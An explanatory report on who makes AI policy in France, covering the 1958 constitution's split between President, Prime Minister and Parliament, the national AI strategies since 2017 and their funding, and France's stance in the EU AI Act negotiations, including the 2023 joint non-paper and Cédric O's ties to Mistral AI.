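# Who decides AI policy in France: the President, the Prime Minister and the bodies around them

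## How the French constitution divides power over policy

In France the President, the Prime Minister and the offices that serve them take most decisions on artificial intelligence (AI), while Parliament legislates on little of it. The constitution of 1958 is the starting point for working out which office controls which decision and where the executive's power stops. None of its articles mentions AI, so a decision about AI follows the rules for the legal act it needs, if any, which may be a decree, a line in the budget, a treaty or a statute.

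The constitution founded the Fifth Republic, France's current regime. Voters approved it by referendum on 28 September 1958, with 85.1 per cent of votes cast in favour. It has been revised twenty-five times, according to the official edition, Vie publique's *Constitution française du 4 octobre 1958* (2024). The revisions of 1962 and 2008 matter most for the balance between President, government and Parliament.

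### Two heads of one executive

Voters elect the President directly for a five-year term. The President's office and staff are usually called "the Élysée", after the palace where the President works. The Prime Minister heads the government, meaning the ministers as a body, and the Prime Minister's office and staff are called "Matignon", after the Hôtel de Matignon, where they are based. Parliament has a lower house, the National Assembly, whose deputies (577 at most) voters elect directly, and an upper house, the Senate, whose members are elected indirectly. A government can stay in office only while the Assembly tolerates it, whether or not the Senate does.

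Article 5 describes the President as an arbiter who keeps the public authorities working and ensures the continuity of the state. Under Article 8 the President appoints the Prime Minister and, on the Prime Minister's proposal, the other ministers. Article 12 allows the President to dissolve the National Assembly, but not twice within a year. Under Article 13 the President signs ordinances and any decrees that the Council of Ministers has discussed, and appoints senior officials, including the directors of central government departments. (A decree is a binding rule or appointment that the President or the Prime Minister signs without a vote in Parliament.) The President also commands the armed forces and chairs the defence councils under Article 15, and negotiates and ratifies treaties under Article 52. Most presidential acts also need the Prime Minister's countersignature. Article 19 exempts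 a few, including the choice of a Prime Minister and the dissolution of the Assembly, but it does not exempt decrees.

On the text of the constitution alone, AI policy belongs to the Prime Minister's office. The President's listed powers do not include policy, which Article 20 assigns to the government. WIPO's English version of the *Constitution of October 4, 1958* reads: "The Government shall determine and conduct the policy of the Nation." The same article puts the civil service at the government's disposal and makes the government answerable to Parliament. Under Article 21, the Prime Minister directs the government's action, ensures that statutes take effect, and makes regulations, except for the decrees that Article 13 reserves to the President.

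In practice, the President has mostly had the key role since 1962. A revision of 6 November 1962 introduced the direct election of the President, and Università di Bari's *La Constitution française, un texte composite* ranks it as the most important of all the revisions. Legislationline, the legal database of the OSCE's human rights office, traces the President's role partly to the constitution's text and partly to the history of the Fifth Republic, beginning with how Charles de Gaulle filled the office.

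A President whose supporters hold the Assembly can set the direction of policy, but this power is more political than legal, since no article of the constitution grants it. Many of those supporters owe their seats to the presidential campaign, and the Prime Minister leads them on the President's behalf. Under Article 8, the President can accept a Prime Minister's resignation but cannot dismiss a Prime Minister, though one who leads the President's majority generally resigns when asked. The President also chairs the Council of Ministers (Article 9), which every government bill must go through before it reaches Parliament. Ministers then carry out the President's policy under their own signatures.

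In a cohabitation, when the Prime Minister comes from a majority in the Assembly that opposes the President, the Prime Minister governs much as Articles 20 and 21 are written. In December 2026 France had neither a cohabitation nor a presidential majority. The Assembly has had no majority since Emmanuel Macron dissolved it in 2024, as Blick's *Impasse budgétaire en France* reported, and Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu leads a minority government, whose parties hold fewer than half the seats. The President appointed him, and he remains in office because opposition parties choose not to bring him down. A reading of the constitution that stresses the government's power fits the wording of Article 20 and describes cohabitation well, but for the years of presidential majority it mainly describes who signed decisions rather than who made them.

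The constitution splits responsibility for defence between the President and the Prime Minister. Article 21 makes the Prime Minister "responsible for national defence", but the President chairs the defence councils. The President therefore becomes more involved in an AI question once officials treat it as a matter of national security.

### What needs a statute and what does not

Under the Third and Fourth Republics, a statute was any act that Parliament passed, whatever its subject, and the executive made regulations mainly to apply statutes. The drafters of the 1958 constitution limited statute to certain matters, as the Assemblée nationale's guide to its procedure, *Le domaine de la loi*, explains. Article 34 lists these matters, known together as the domain of statute, and Article 37 leaves everything else to regulation. Michel Debré, who led the drafting, told the Conseil d'État (the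 government's legal adviser and the highest administrative court) that the old confusion of statute, regulation and individual measure was absurd.

Parliament sets the rules for some of the matters listed in Article 34. These include taxes, crimes and the more serious offences with their penalties, the guarantees that protect civil liberties, and the creation of new categories of public establishment (a public body with its own legal personality). For others, such as education, property, civil and commercial obligations, and labour law, Parliament lays down only the fundamental principles and decrees supply the detail. Finance acts determine what the state raises and spends. The article does not mention industrial strategy, research or the internal organisation of ministries, which make up much of what governments call AI policy.

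The line between statute and regulation is flexible, and it has moved mostly in Parliament's favour. On 30 July 1982 the Constitutional Council, the body that reviews statutes against the constitution, held that a provision is not unconstitutional merely because Parliament has put a regulatory matter into a statute. The government can accept such a provision, object to it during the debate under Article 41, or later ask the Council under Article 37 to reclassify it, after which a decree can amend it. The Assemblée nationale counts 297 requests for reclassification between 1958 and 2022. The Council found the provisions wholly regulatory in 225 cases, partly so in 60, and properly legislative in 12. The government invokes Article 41 less often, and only occasionally since 1980, although in 2005 the Assembly's president rejected 14,587 amendments to a postal bill at first reading at the government's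 request. The Council has ruled on only 11 Article 41 disputes since 1958.

Elina Lemaire's university course presents Article 41 as a protection for the executive's own rule-making power, as its drafters intended. Association Henri Capitant's *Le constitutionnalisme français* (2022) instead emphasises that the Constitutional Council, which was meant in 1958 to divide powers between government and Parliament, has become the guarantor that democracy functions properly. For AI, this means that Parliament could put much of the field into statute if the government let it. The law closes few AI questions to Parliament, which is more often left out because the executive can act without its approval.

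The Council is stricter about the opposite fault, in which Parliament leaves the government to settle by decree what the constitution requires Parliament to define itself. A statute on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, could not simply leave ministers to decide who has which duties and what the penalties are.

### How a government steers Parliament

When a policy does need a statute, the government has unusually strong tools for getting it passed. According to a paper from IFLA, the international federation of library associations, this arrangement is usually called "rationalised parliamentarism", meaning that Parliament legislates within rules that restrict how it does so.

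The government has priority over much of parliament's time. Under Article 48, each house sets its own agenda, but in two sitting weeks out of four it must give priority to the texts the government chooses, in the order the government wants. Budget bills also get priority whenever the government requests it. Opposition and minority groups get one day a month. A member's bill on AI has to fit into the remaining time.

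The constitution restricts members of Parliament more tightly on money. Under Article 40, their bills and amendments are inadmissible if they would reduce public revenue or create or increase public spending. Each house's Bureau, its governing committee, checks whether members' bills comply, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Procédure législative*. The 2001 organic law on finance acts relaxes the rule slightly in budget debates by letting members move credits between programmes within the same "mission", a broad heading of state spending. A deputy who wants more money for AI safety testing must therefore take it from another programme in the same mission or persuade a minister to table the amendment.

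The government can also demand a block vote under the third paragraph of Article 44, which is a single vote on all or part of a bill with only the amendments the government has proposed or accepted. If the two houses still disagree at the end of the procedure, the government may ask the National Assembly to decide alone (Article 45).

Under Article 38, the government can ask Parliament to authorise it, for a limited time, to make rules by ordinance that would normally need a statute. The Council of Ministers adopts the ordinance after the Conseil d'État has given an opinion, the President signs it, and it takes effect on publication. It lapses if the government fails to table a ratification bill by the date in the enabling act, and only an express vote ratifies it. The Assemblée nationale's *Initiative parlementaire* lists requests for ordinances among the initiatives that only the government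 can take, along with programming acts and bills to ratify treaties. The need for the President's signature can be an obstacle when the President and Prime Minister disagree, as in 1986, when François Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances.

The best-known tool is the third paragraph of Article 49, called "49.3". After the Council of Ministers has discussed the matter, the Prime Minister can stake the government's survival on a bill. Debate then stops, and the bill passes in the Assembly without a vote unless deputies table a motion of censure within twenty-four hours and then carry it. A tenth of the deputies must sign the motion, and the vote cannot take place until forty-eight hours after they table it. The motion needs the votes of a majority of all members, or 289 when all 577 seats are filled, so abstentions and absences have the same effect as votes against it.

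Before the 2008 revision, a Prime Minister could use Article 49.3 on any bill. Now the Prime Minister can use it without limit on the state and social security budgets, but on only one other bill per session. A government determined to pass an AI law could choose that as the one other bill.

The debate over the 2027 budget in the autumn of 2026 showed how this works without a majority. The Assembly rejected the budget at first reading, and the government's original text went on to the Senate, as RTL's *Budget 2027* (2026) reported on 5 November. On 2 December the Council of Ministers authorised Lecornu to use 49.3. Boursorama's *Lecornu prêt à risquer la censure sur les budgets* (2026) explained that if the Assembly censures the government, the government falls and the budget goes back into the parliamentary process unadopted. Michel Barnier's government fell this way in December 2024, over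 the social security budget.

The alternative was Article 47, which lets the government bring the budget into force by ordinance, with no enabling act, if Parliament has not decided within seventy days. No government of the Fifth Republic had ever done so. Mediafax's *Franța. Premierul ia în calcul trecerea proiectului de buget pentru 2027*, citing Reuters, noted the advantage that an ordinance would put the original budget into force even if the government fell. But an ordinance probably has to keep to the text as first tabled, whereas 49.3 lets the Prime Minister add concessions, as Boursorama's *Le 49.3, option privilégiée d'une équation budgétaire impossible* (2026) explained. Lecornu needed either the Socialists or the far-right Rassemblement national to abstain on the censure motion, and he offered more than a billion euros of extra measures while he looked for a deal. Opponents describe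 49.3 as the executive forcing its way through, which is fair when the government has a majority. For a minority government, it is closer to a bargaining procedure, in which parties that would never vote for a text negotiate what they will get in return for letting it pass.

### What Parliament can do on its own

Parliament's own tools mostly let it gather information and put pressure on the government. Members question the government in at least one sitting a week. According to the Assemblée nationale's *La séance plénière*, one week in four is set aside for oversight and policy evaluation, outside the budget season. Either house can create a committee of inquiry under Article 51-2 to gather evidence. The Cour des comptes, the state auditor, helps Parliament check how the government spends money and whether its policies work.

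Article 88-4 deals with the European Union, where much AI law now originates. The government must pass draft EU legislation to both houses of parliament as soon as it reaches the Council of the EU, the body in which national ministers negotiate. Either house may then adopt a resolution on the draft, or on any other document from an EU institution, but the article does not oblige ministers to follow it. Article 88-6 gives parliament a stronger power, though only over whether the EU should be acting at all. Either house may challenge an adopted EU act before the Court of Justice for breaching subsidiarity, the principle that the EU acts only where member states cannot do the job well enough themselves. Sixty deputies or sixty senators can force such a challenge.

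Some presidential appointments also go to a vote in the relevant committee of each house of Parliament, and the two committees can block a candidate if at least three-fifths of their combined votes are against. An organic law lists the posts covered, so the committees can block the appointment of an AI body's head only if Parliament puts that post on the list.

Deputies can also censure the government when no bill is at stake. A tenth of them can table a motion at any time during a session, within limits on how many each may sign, and the same absolute majority brings the government down. Article 50 then obliges the Prime Minister to resign, but the President stays. Parliament can remove a President only under Article 68, by a two-thirds majority, for a breach of duty plainly incompatible with the office. If deputies censure the government over an AI policy that the President in fact directed,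 the Prime Minister is therefore the one who must resign.

### Six AI decisions under these rules

The table applies the articles to six decisions that a French government might take about AI.

| Decision | Instrument | Who signs | Does Parliament vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a national AI strategy | None; a speech or document is enough (Articles 20, 21) | Nobody has to; the President or the Prime Minister announces it | No, unless the government chooses a programming act |
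| Create an institute to evaluate AI models | A decree, or an internal decision if it sits within existing services (Article 37) | The Prime Minister, with the ministers concerned; the President if the decree goes through the Council of Ministers | No, unless it is an independent authority or a new category of public body |
| Fund the institute | The annual finance act (Articles 34, 47) | The President promulgates, the Prime Minister countersigns | Yes, though 49.3 can replace the Assembly's vote and a budget ordinance can replace the act |
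| Take a position in EU talks | None; instructions to negotiators (Articles 20, 88-4) | Nobody signs a legal act; the government decides | No; either house may pass a resolution |
| Sign an international declaration | None if it is not binding (Articles 52, 53) | The President, the Prime Minister or a minister | No; yes for a treaty that changes statute law or commits state money |
| Impose duties with fines on AI developers | A statute, or an ordinance under an enabling act (Articles 34, 38) | The President promulgates the act or signs the ordinance, the Prime Minister countersigns | Yes, on the bill or on the enabling act; 49.3 can replace the Assembly's vote |

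A strategy doesn't need an act of parliament because it changes nobody's rights. It sets priorities for the ministries, which Article 20 already places under the government. A government may also put its aims into a programming act, as provided for in Article 34. This would give them parliament's endorsement but also expose the text to amendment, which a minority government has reason to avoid. Without such an act, the strategy does not bind later governments.

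Whether the executive can create the institute by decree depends on the institute's form and powers. Article 34 reserves to statute the creation of *categories* of public establishment, so adding an establishment to an existing category takes only a decree, and setting up a team inside an existing service may take less than that. The executive created INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, without a statute. But an organic law of 2017 reserves to statute the creation of independent administrative authorities, the form France uses for regulators that ministers cannot instruct. An institute with the power to make an unwilling company hand over a model for testing would be imposing a duty, which the last row of the table covers. An institute created by decree alone would therefore depend on the executive, which could abolish it by a later decree, and on developers'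 willingness to cooperate.

Parliament must approve funding every year, but it votes on broad budget categories called missions, and a small institute takes up only a few lines in an annex to one of them. Ministers can also second staff to the institute from bodies that are already funded. The annual vote is therefore more a chance for deputies to ask about the institute than to decide on it, and Article 40 of the Constitution stops them from increasing the total.

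For EU negotiations, the constitution requires only that Parliament see the draft. French ministers, not deputies, vote on an EU regulation in Brussels. Parliament's lack of a vote matters more here than it would for a speech, because a regulation applies directly in France once the EU adopts it and can impose duties on companies that would otherwise require a French statute.

The executive can sign a non-binding international declaration without a vote in Parliament. Article 53 requires an act of Parliament before France ratifies certain treaties, including those that commit state finances, change matters governed by statute or concern international organisation. A non-binding text does none of this. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the Élysée issued on 9 November 2026, is one such declaration. If its signatories turned it into a treaty with an inspection body and a budget,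 the government would have to submit a ratification bill to both houses.

Fines on developers, like the institute's budget, have to go through Parliament at some stage. For fines, this is because the preamble of the constitution incorporates the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, printed at the end of *Constitution du 4 octobre 1958* (2023). Under Article 5 of the Declaration, nobody can be forced to do what the law does not order, and under Article 8, punishment requires a law that was in force before the offence. The Constitutional Council has long applied the Article 8 rule to administrative fines as well as criminal ones. Article 34 of the constitution gives further grounds for requiring a law, since duties on a company affect its liberties, its commercial obligations and the penalties it faces.

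The government can define minor offences, called *contraventions*, by decree, but it cannot make them punishable by prison. The Penal Code caps the ordinary fine at 1,500 euros for an individual and 7,500 euros for a company, a negligible sum for the developer of a frontier model. Parliament must pass a law to impose heavier penalties. A deputy can propose one that includes duties and fines, but under Article 40 only the government can propose a new authority to enforce them, because it would cost public money.

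## The first national AI strategy, 2017 to 2022

The French government took up AI shortly before Emmanuel Macron became President. His predecessor, François Hollande, attended the presentation of a first plan, France IA, in Paris on 21 March 2017, according to the Observatoire de l'IA de Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Chronologie des principales actions des autorités publiques françaises sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2022). That month, the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot presented a report on AI for OPECST, Parliament's joint office for assessing science and technology. Hollande left office two months later, and the new government started again on a plan for AI.

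In September 2017 Macron's first Prime Minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Cédric Villani to work out a national AI strategy. Villani, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2010, had just become a deputy in the National Assembly for Macron's party. He worked as a deputy on temporary assignment to the government, a status that lasts six months at most, so he reported to the Prime Minister and not to the Assembly.

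Villani published his report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, in March 2018. In a speech at the Collège de France on 29 March, the President presented a strategy based on the report, with about 1.5 billion euros of public money for 2018 to 2022. According to the Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he named four aims: research and higher education, open data, support for the industries that AI would affect most, and an ethical framework.

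The Prime Minister commissioned the work, as Article 20 would suggest, but the President announced the result, and officials treated his speech as their instructions. In OPECST's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019), Pailhès, the first national coordinator for AI, said that the task was to carry out the President's speech and the strategy he had defined. In the Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the government still credited the President with initiating the strategy and carrying it forward since 2017.

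### What Parliament voted on

Parliament never voted on the strategy, and most of the money came from budgets it had already approved for other purposes. The Cour des comptes found that the state moved money out of ministries' existing programmes and drew on general funds for industrial innovation, public service reform and skills. The state also used the second and third rounds of the Programme d'investissements d'avenir (PIA), then the state investment programme. This allowed the executive to announce the first phase and start it quickly, without setting up new schemes.

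Pailhès told OPECST that the strategy came with 1.5 billion euros in additional funding. That may be right if "additional" means more money for AI than before, but most of the money did not add to the state budget.

Parliament did legislate on two parts of the strategy. The military programming act for 2019 to 2025, passed in the summer of 2018, provided for spending about 100 million euros a year on military AI. Parliament also set out the tasks of the Health Data Hub, a platform that gives researchers access to health data, in the legislative part of the Public Health Code. AI was a small part of both bills.

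Otherwise, deputies could question ministers. In 2023 the deputy Philippe Pradal, in *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*, asked the research minister about the future of an AI institute on the Côte d'Azur, one of four that the strategy had created. It was unclear how the institute would be funded after December of that year.

### The coordinator and the ministries

Villani's report recommended that someone coordinate AI policy across ministries. Pailhès held this role until November 2019 at the state's digital directorate, a service of the Prime Minister now called Dinum. In March 2020 the government moved the post to the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), the department of the Ministry of the Economy that handles AI industry and regulation, because the industrial side of the strategy was becoming more important. Renaud Vedel, a prefect, held the post there. Guillaume Avrin, who had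 run the AI section of the national testing laboratory, succeeded him in January 2023, according to a government press release (Gouvernement français, 2023).

The coordinator had no authority over ministries. Pailhès told OPECST that teams of five to ten people carried out the plan in each of its five main fields: research, the economy, health, the armed forces and public administration. His own job was to bring those teams together, check that ministries did what they had announced, help with work that needed longer preparation, and look after subjects that no ministry was responsible for. Villani, who attended the hearing, said that his report had become a spreadsheet of about sixty lines, which Pailhès kept up to date. Some administrations started AI projects without telling Pailhès. For example, he did not follow the customs service's use of data.

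A coordinator of this kind depends on the Prime Minister's staff, who settle disputes between ministries. The move to the DGE took the post from the Prime Minister's services into one of the ministries it was meant to coordinate. The coordinator also had essentially no help beyond one deputy.

Other bodies carried out most of the strategy. Inria, the national computer science institute, coordinated research. The Ministry of the Armed Forces ran the defence part, Dinum the reform of public administration, and the DGE the economic part. The national research agency (ANR) and the public investment bank (Bpifrance) selected and funded projects. The Cour des comptes counted more than twenty bodies with a direct role, and these roles were not always clearly defined. A steering committee brought together nine ministries and several of these bodies. The defence part, about a quarter of the money,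 belonged to the strategy mainly in name, since the ministry continued to manage it separately.

### How France 2030 and the PIA work

Most budget lines pay for a known activity over one year. Since 2010, the state has also run investment programmes for which Parliament approves a large sum covering several years, and the executive then chooses the projects. The first PIA was worth 35 billion euros. In October 2021, the President announced the PIAs' successor, France 2030, which is worth 54 billion euros and absorbed the fourth and last PIA.

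Parliament votes on two amounts in the budget. Commitment authority is the most the state may promise to pay, including in later years, while payment credits are the most it may pay out in the coming year. In autumn 2021 the government amended its own budget bill for 2022 to add 34 billion euros of commitment authority for France 2030, but only 3.5 billion euros of payment credits. Parliament thus authorised several years of spending commitments at once. The bill had no separate line for AI.

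The General Secretariat for Investment (SGPI), which serves the Prime Minister, then manages the money together with the ministries. France 2030 has 40.5 billion euros for chosen sectors and technologies and 13.5 billion for research, training and innovation in general. For the 40.5 billion, the government drew up about twenty "acceleration strategies", each setting priorities for one field. The DGE coordinates the AI strategy, and the SGPI coordinates several others, including those on quantum technologies and cybersecurity.

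To spend the money, the ANR or Bpifrance publishes a call for projects. The ANR convenes an international jury to assess the applications and proposes a list of winners to the Prime Minister. It then signs the contracts, pays the grants and checks on progress. Bpifrance follows similar steps but does not use outside experts or juries.

Ministers' announcements of AI funding from France 2030 therefore usually assign money that Parliament has already authorised, so no new vote is needed. Parliament still votes on payment credits every year and could cut them. But that vote covers far more than AI, and by then the state may have signed contracts that it must honour.

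The executive can also reverse a decision after announcing it. In October 2021 the Prime Minister announced a research programme on digital technology and education, for which the state had planned 77 million euros. The state cancelled the programme after more than two years of work.

Parliament can examine the results afterwards. The head of the Cour des comptes wrote to the Prime Minister about the PIA on 28 July 2021. The Cour later took its findings, including criticisms of how the state measured and evaluated performance, to the finance committee of the Assemblée nationale.

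### The second phase, launched in 2021

The government launched the second phase of the AI strategy on 8 November 2021, less than a month after the President announced France 2030. The President had announced the first phase himself, but he left the digital minister, Cédric O, and the research minister, Frédérique Vidal, to announce the second (Le Voyer, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, 2023). The aim moved from research towards training people and getting companies to use AI.

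The Ministère de l'Économie's press kit *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2021) put the total at 2.22 billion euros over five years, although its table adds up to 2.14 billion. About 1.5 billion was public money, including 557 million from the fourth PIA and some 700 million from France 2030. Ministers announced how they would use the France 2030 money while Parliament was still debating the 2022 budget bill, which had to authorise it.

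Most of the second phase started only in 2023, and the state eventually planned about 1.1 billion euros for it, a third less than ministers had announced.

### The Cour des comptes on money and steering

In April 2023 the Cour des comptes published an evaluation of the first phase. According to SCAI's *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy in artificial intelligence* (2023), the evaluation covered research and higher education, the largest parts, and put the initial public funding for the whole strategy at 1,527 million euros.

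The Cour des comptes was fairly positive about the research. It judged that the strategy had sent a strong political signal and that putting research first had kept France from falling behind. It also found that the four new institutes had begun to give French AI research a structure it had lacked, although their funding was too short-term.

The Cour was much more critical of how the strategy was steered. Officials had gradually stopped collecting the indicators that tracked the strategy's implementation and had not replaced them with other performance measures. Because the strategy drew on so many existing funds, its spending was also hard to follow and its future funding was uncertain. The Cour asked for a single budget document on AI policy, which the government only partly produced, and for shared objectives and indicators, which it did not set until 2024.

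In its follow-up report of November 2025, the Cour tried to work out how much the state had committed. The table compares the Cour's figures with those the government published when it launched the second phase. All are in millions of euros of public money.

| Part of the strategy | Initially planned (Cour des comptes) | Government's figures, 2021 (Ministère de l'Économie) | Finally committed (Cour des comptes) |
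|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 | 469 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 334 | 366 |
| Public administration and data | 154 | 204 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 290 | 114 |
| Higher education, excluding doctorates | 128 | 46 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,342 | 1,272 |

Research received about a third more than planned, while the economic part received less than a third of its planned budget and the higher education part never started. The last column is approximate because the administrations had kept no full record and struggled to reconstruct one. Much of the disagreement is over how much of a general fund to count as AI spending. In ActuIA (2024), Avrin, the coordinator since 2023, gave an even higher figure for the first phase, 1.85 billion euros.

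Deputies had no vote on the 1.5 billion euros as a whole, and could not reliably find out afterwards how much of it the state had spent.

### What became of Villani's proposals on risk and ethics

One of the main parts of Villani's report covered ethics, including automated decisions that people cannot understand or challenge, discrimination, and autonomous weapons. Its proposals included a group of sworn public experts who could audit algorithms, assessments of whether a system might discriminate, and a national ethics committee for digital technology and AI. It also warned of dangers at work, which Vie publique's *Le développement de l'intelligence artificielle* lists as workers losing their expertise, becoming less engaged as human contact declines, and handing more decisions to machines. Villani's report predates today's general-purpose models, and it did not propose testing AI models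 for dangerous capabilities.

Some reviewers doubted that the report would change much. Olivier Ezratty found many of its ideas interesting but thought many others were bureaucratic or would have little impact. According to the Cour des comptes, about a third of the recommendations were still largely undone in 2025, so the government had at least acted on most of them.

Ethics did less well than research. The President had made it one of his four aims, but Pailhès told OPECST that it was an "orphan" subject because France has no ministry of ethics, and that it fell to him even though he had no authority over the ministries whose systems raised the problems. The Cour des comptes found that, apart from research, the first phase left aside most of what the President had announced.

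Smaller measures followed, including two ethics committees that could only advise. In December 2019 the Prime Minister had a pilot committee for digital technology set up. In January 2020 the Ministry of the Armed Forces gained its own committee, which issued an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons in April 2021.

The government also paid for research on how to check AI systems. In July 2018 it launched a "grand challenge" on certifying AI, which the SGPI managed. In the second phase, it set aside 111 million euros of public money for "trusted AI", which the Ministère de l'Économie defined as technologies for evaluating, auditing and certifying algorithms. But during the first phase, it did not create the sworn auditors Villani had proposed.

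## How France takes its position on EU AI law, 2021 to 2026

France has left most of the binding rules on AI models to the European Union. The main text is the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021. Because the Act is a regulation, it needs no French statute to take effect, unlike EU directives such as the one behind the overdue cybersecurity bill. France therefore influences the Act by negotiating it, and the executive decides what French negotiators ask for.

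### From a Commission draft to a French vote

The General Secretariat for European Affairs (SGAE), which works under the Prime Minister, puts together France's position. A decree of 17 October 2005 and a Prime Minister's circular of 21 March 1994 set its rules. The government cited both in its answer to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 64615*, in which a deputy asked how the SGAE keeps French members of the European Parliament informed. The government can change these rules without asking the French Parliament.

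When the Commission publishes a draft, the SGAE passes it to the ministries concerned, which send back comments. On AI, the DGE represents the interests of industry, the Ministry of Culture those of copyright holders, and the Ministry of the Interior those of the police. SGAE officials then look for a position that all the ministries can accept. An official who presented the SGAE to the Assemblée nationale described its central task as keeping French positions united and consistent at every stage of every negotiation.

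If the ministries still disagree, the SGAE proposes an answer and Matignon decides. The Élysée can also step in, and when the President and the Prime Minister come from the same camp, the President's advisers usually prevail on a subject he follows closely. Sometimes one person works at both levels, as Philippe Léglise-Costa did from 2014 to 2017, when he headed the SGAE while advising President Hollande on Europe. Magnier (2016) called this strong centralisation the backbone of French action in Europe and noted that the SGAE's role had grown since 2005, but he thought it essential that ministries keep some freedom to negotiate.

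The SGAE then sends instructions to France's permanent representation in Brussels, which is in effect its embassy to the EU. The representation's diplomats negotiate in working groups, and the ambassador negotiates in Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, where governments settle most questions before ministers meet. According to Lanore (2020), in *L'administration française et l'Union européenne*, the SGAE's legal adviser traditionally comes from the Conseil d'État and later takes the same job at the representation.

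Ministers vote last, in the Council of the EU. A regulation like the AI Act needs the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. At least four countries with more than 35 per cent of the population between them can block it. The Council must also agree the text with the European Parliament, in closed meetings with the Commission called trilogues. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for all the governments. France can influence the presidency mainly by threatening to vote against the result.

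The French Parliament takes part early, through non-binding resolutions under Article 88-4. By convention, French negotiators temporarily withhold their agreement when a resolution is pending, which gives deputies and senators time but no veto. The government does not normally publish its instructions to negotiators, so members of Parliament may learn of a change in France's position from the press.

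### The joint paper of November 2023

The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. Sorting by use left a gap for general-purpose models, also called foundation models, which can serve many uses. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament added duties for developers of these models to its version of the Act, adopted in June 2023.

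Spain, which held the Council presidency in autumn 2023, proposed stricter requirements for more powerful models. The talks made progress until France, Germany and Italy objected in November, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The three countries' economy ministers had met in Rome on 30 October to discuss AI. Their governments then set out a shared position in a "non-paper", a document that governments circulate without formally committing themselves to it.

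Journalists obtained the paper around 19 November. It proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to the Reuters report in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explained that the rules would bind only companies that chose to sign up. Developers would publish "model cards" describing a model's capabilities and limits, and a public body could check them. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the governments proposed no sanctions at first but might add them later if companies broke the code.

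The paper does not show which office in Paris had decided France's position, but President Macron defended it in public. In Toulouse on 11 December 2023, three days after negotiators reached a deal on the Act, he warned that Europe could regulate faster and harder than its competitors but would then be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He compared France with the United Kingdom, which had no such rules on foundation models, and said that both were far behind the United States and China. He also wanted the EU to review the rules regularly and change them if they caused Europe to lose its leading companies.

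### Whether to regulate models or their uses

The French government's main public reason was competition. If only a few American companies could afford to comply, strict rules might protect them from European rivals. Cédric O, the digital minister until May 2022 and later a co-founder of the French AI company Mistral AI, made a version of this argument under oath to an Assemblée nationale committee of inquiry on 13 May 2026. He said the rules on powerful models were no problem for Mistral, which had raised a lot of money, but were a problem for small new companies that had to pay for lawyers and compliance staff (*Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026).

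The committee's rapporteur, the Green deputy Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that the Act had not stopped Mistral from growing very well. Cédric O answered that Mistral was founded before the Act, and that the better question was whether anyone could have founded it afterwards. The duties on general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, so Mistral's early growth cannot show what they cost companies. But when Chatelain asked Cédric O which articles caused the trouble, he could not name them, and he had no economic study on the cost of EU digital rules.

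The governments also argued in their joint paper that the risks come from applying AI and not from the technology itself, as Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reported. Cédric O compared AI to a hammer, saying that no law regulates hammers but the law forbids hitting people with one. He saw no sense in treating a powerful model the same way whether it studied clouds for the weather service, helped a laboratory develop medicines or suggested cat videos. He would accept strong duties for risky uses, or for companies with very many users.

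Chatelain replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike. Critics of the joint paper made the more practical objection that a company building a product on someone else's model usually cannot inspect or repair that model. If the rules covered only uses, that company, often a small European one, would be responsible for flaws that only the model's developer could fix.

The case for regulating uses of AI is good in areas like recruitment, where an employer chooses the tool and can check its results. It is much weaker for a model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack, because an attacker will not follow rules on use and only the developer can test the model before release.

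Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that the three governments presented codes of conduct as an alternative to "untested norms". Their argument had some merit, because in 2023 nobody had much experience of regulating foundation models. Critics answered that a code without outside checks or penalties would be little more than a statement of good intentions. In a letter to the German government on 28 November, AI experts warned that leaving foundation models out of the Act would be a historic failure.

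The French position would also have helped the American companies that France wanted to catch up with. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, used internal documents to argue that large technology companies were pushing to limit the rules on foundation models, with support from major member states.

### Mistral AI and Cédric O

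Three former researchers at Google and Meta started Mistral in Paris in April 2023, and the company was worth about 2 billion euros within a year, according to Jacobin (2024). Cédric O, also a co-founder, had advised both the President and the Prime Minister on the digital economy from May 2017 to March 2019, before becoming minister. At the May 2026 hearing, the chair of the committee of inquiry said that Cédric O held his Mistral shares through his consulting company, Nopeunteo, and advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024.

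Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023 and put him in charge of EU relations, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. He also sat on the national committee of AI experts, according to a biography from the Prairie Institute, a Paris AI research centre. So during the last months of the negotiations he was advising the French government on AI while working for a company that the Act would regulate.

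For three years after leaving office, former French ministers need an opinion from the HATVP, the ethics authority for public office-holders, before taking paid work in a company. The HATVP first checks whether taking the job would be a criminal offence, then whether it could compromise the independence of the administration. Former ministers commit the offence if they join or invest in a company that they supervised, or dealt with in certain other ways, during the previous three years. The penalty is up to three years in prison and a fine of 200,000 euros.

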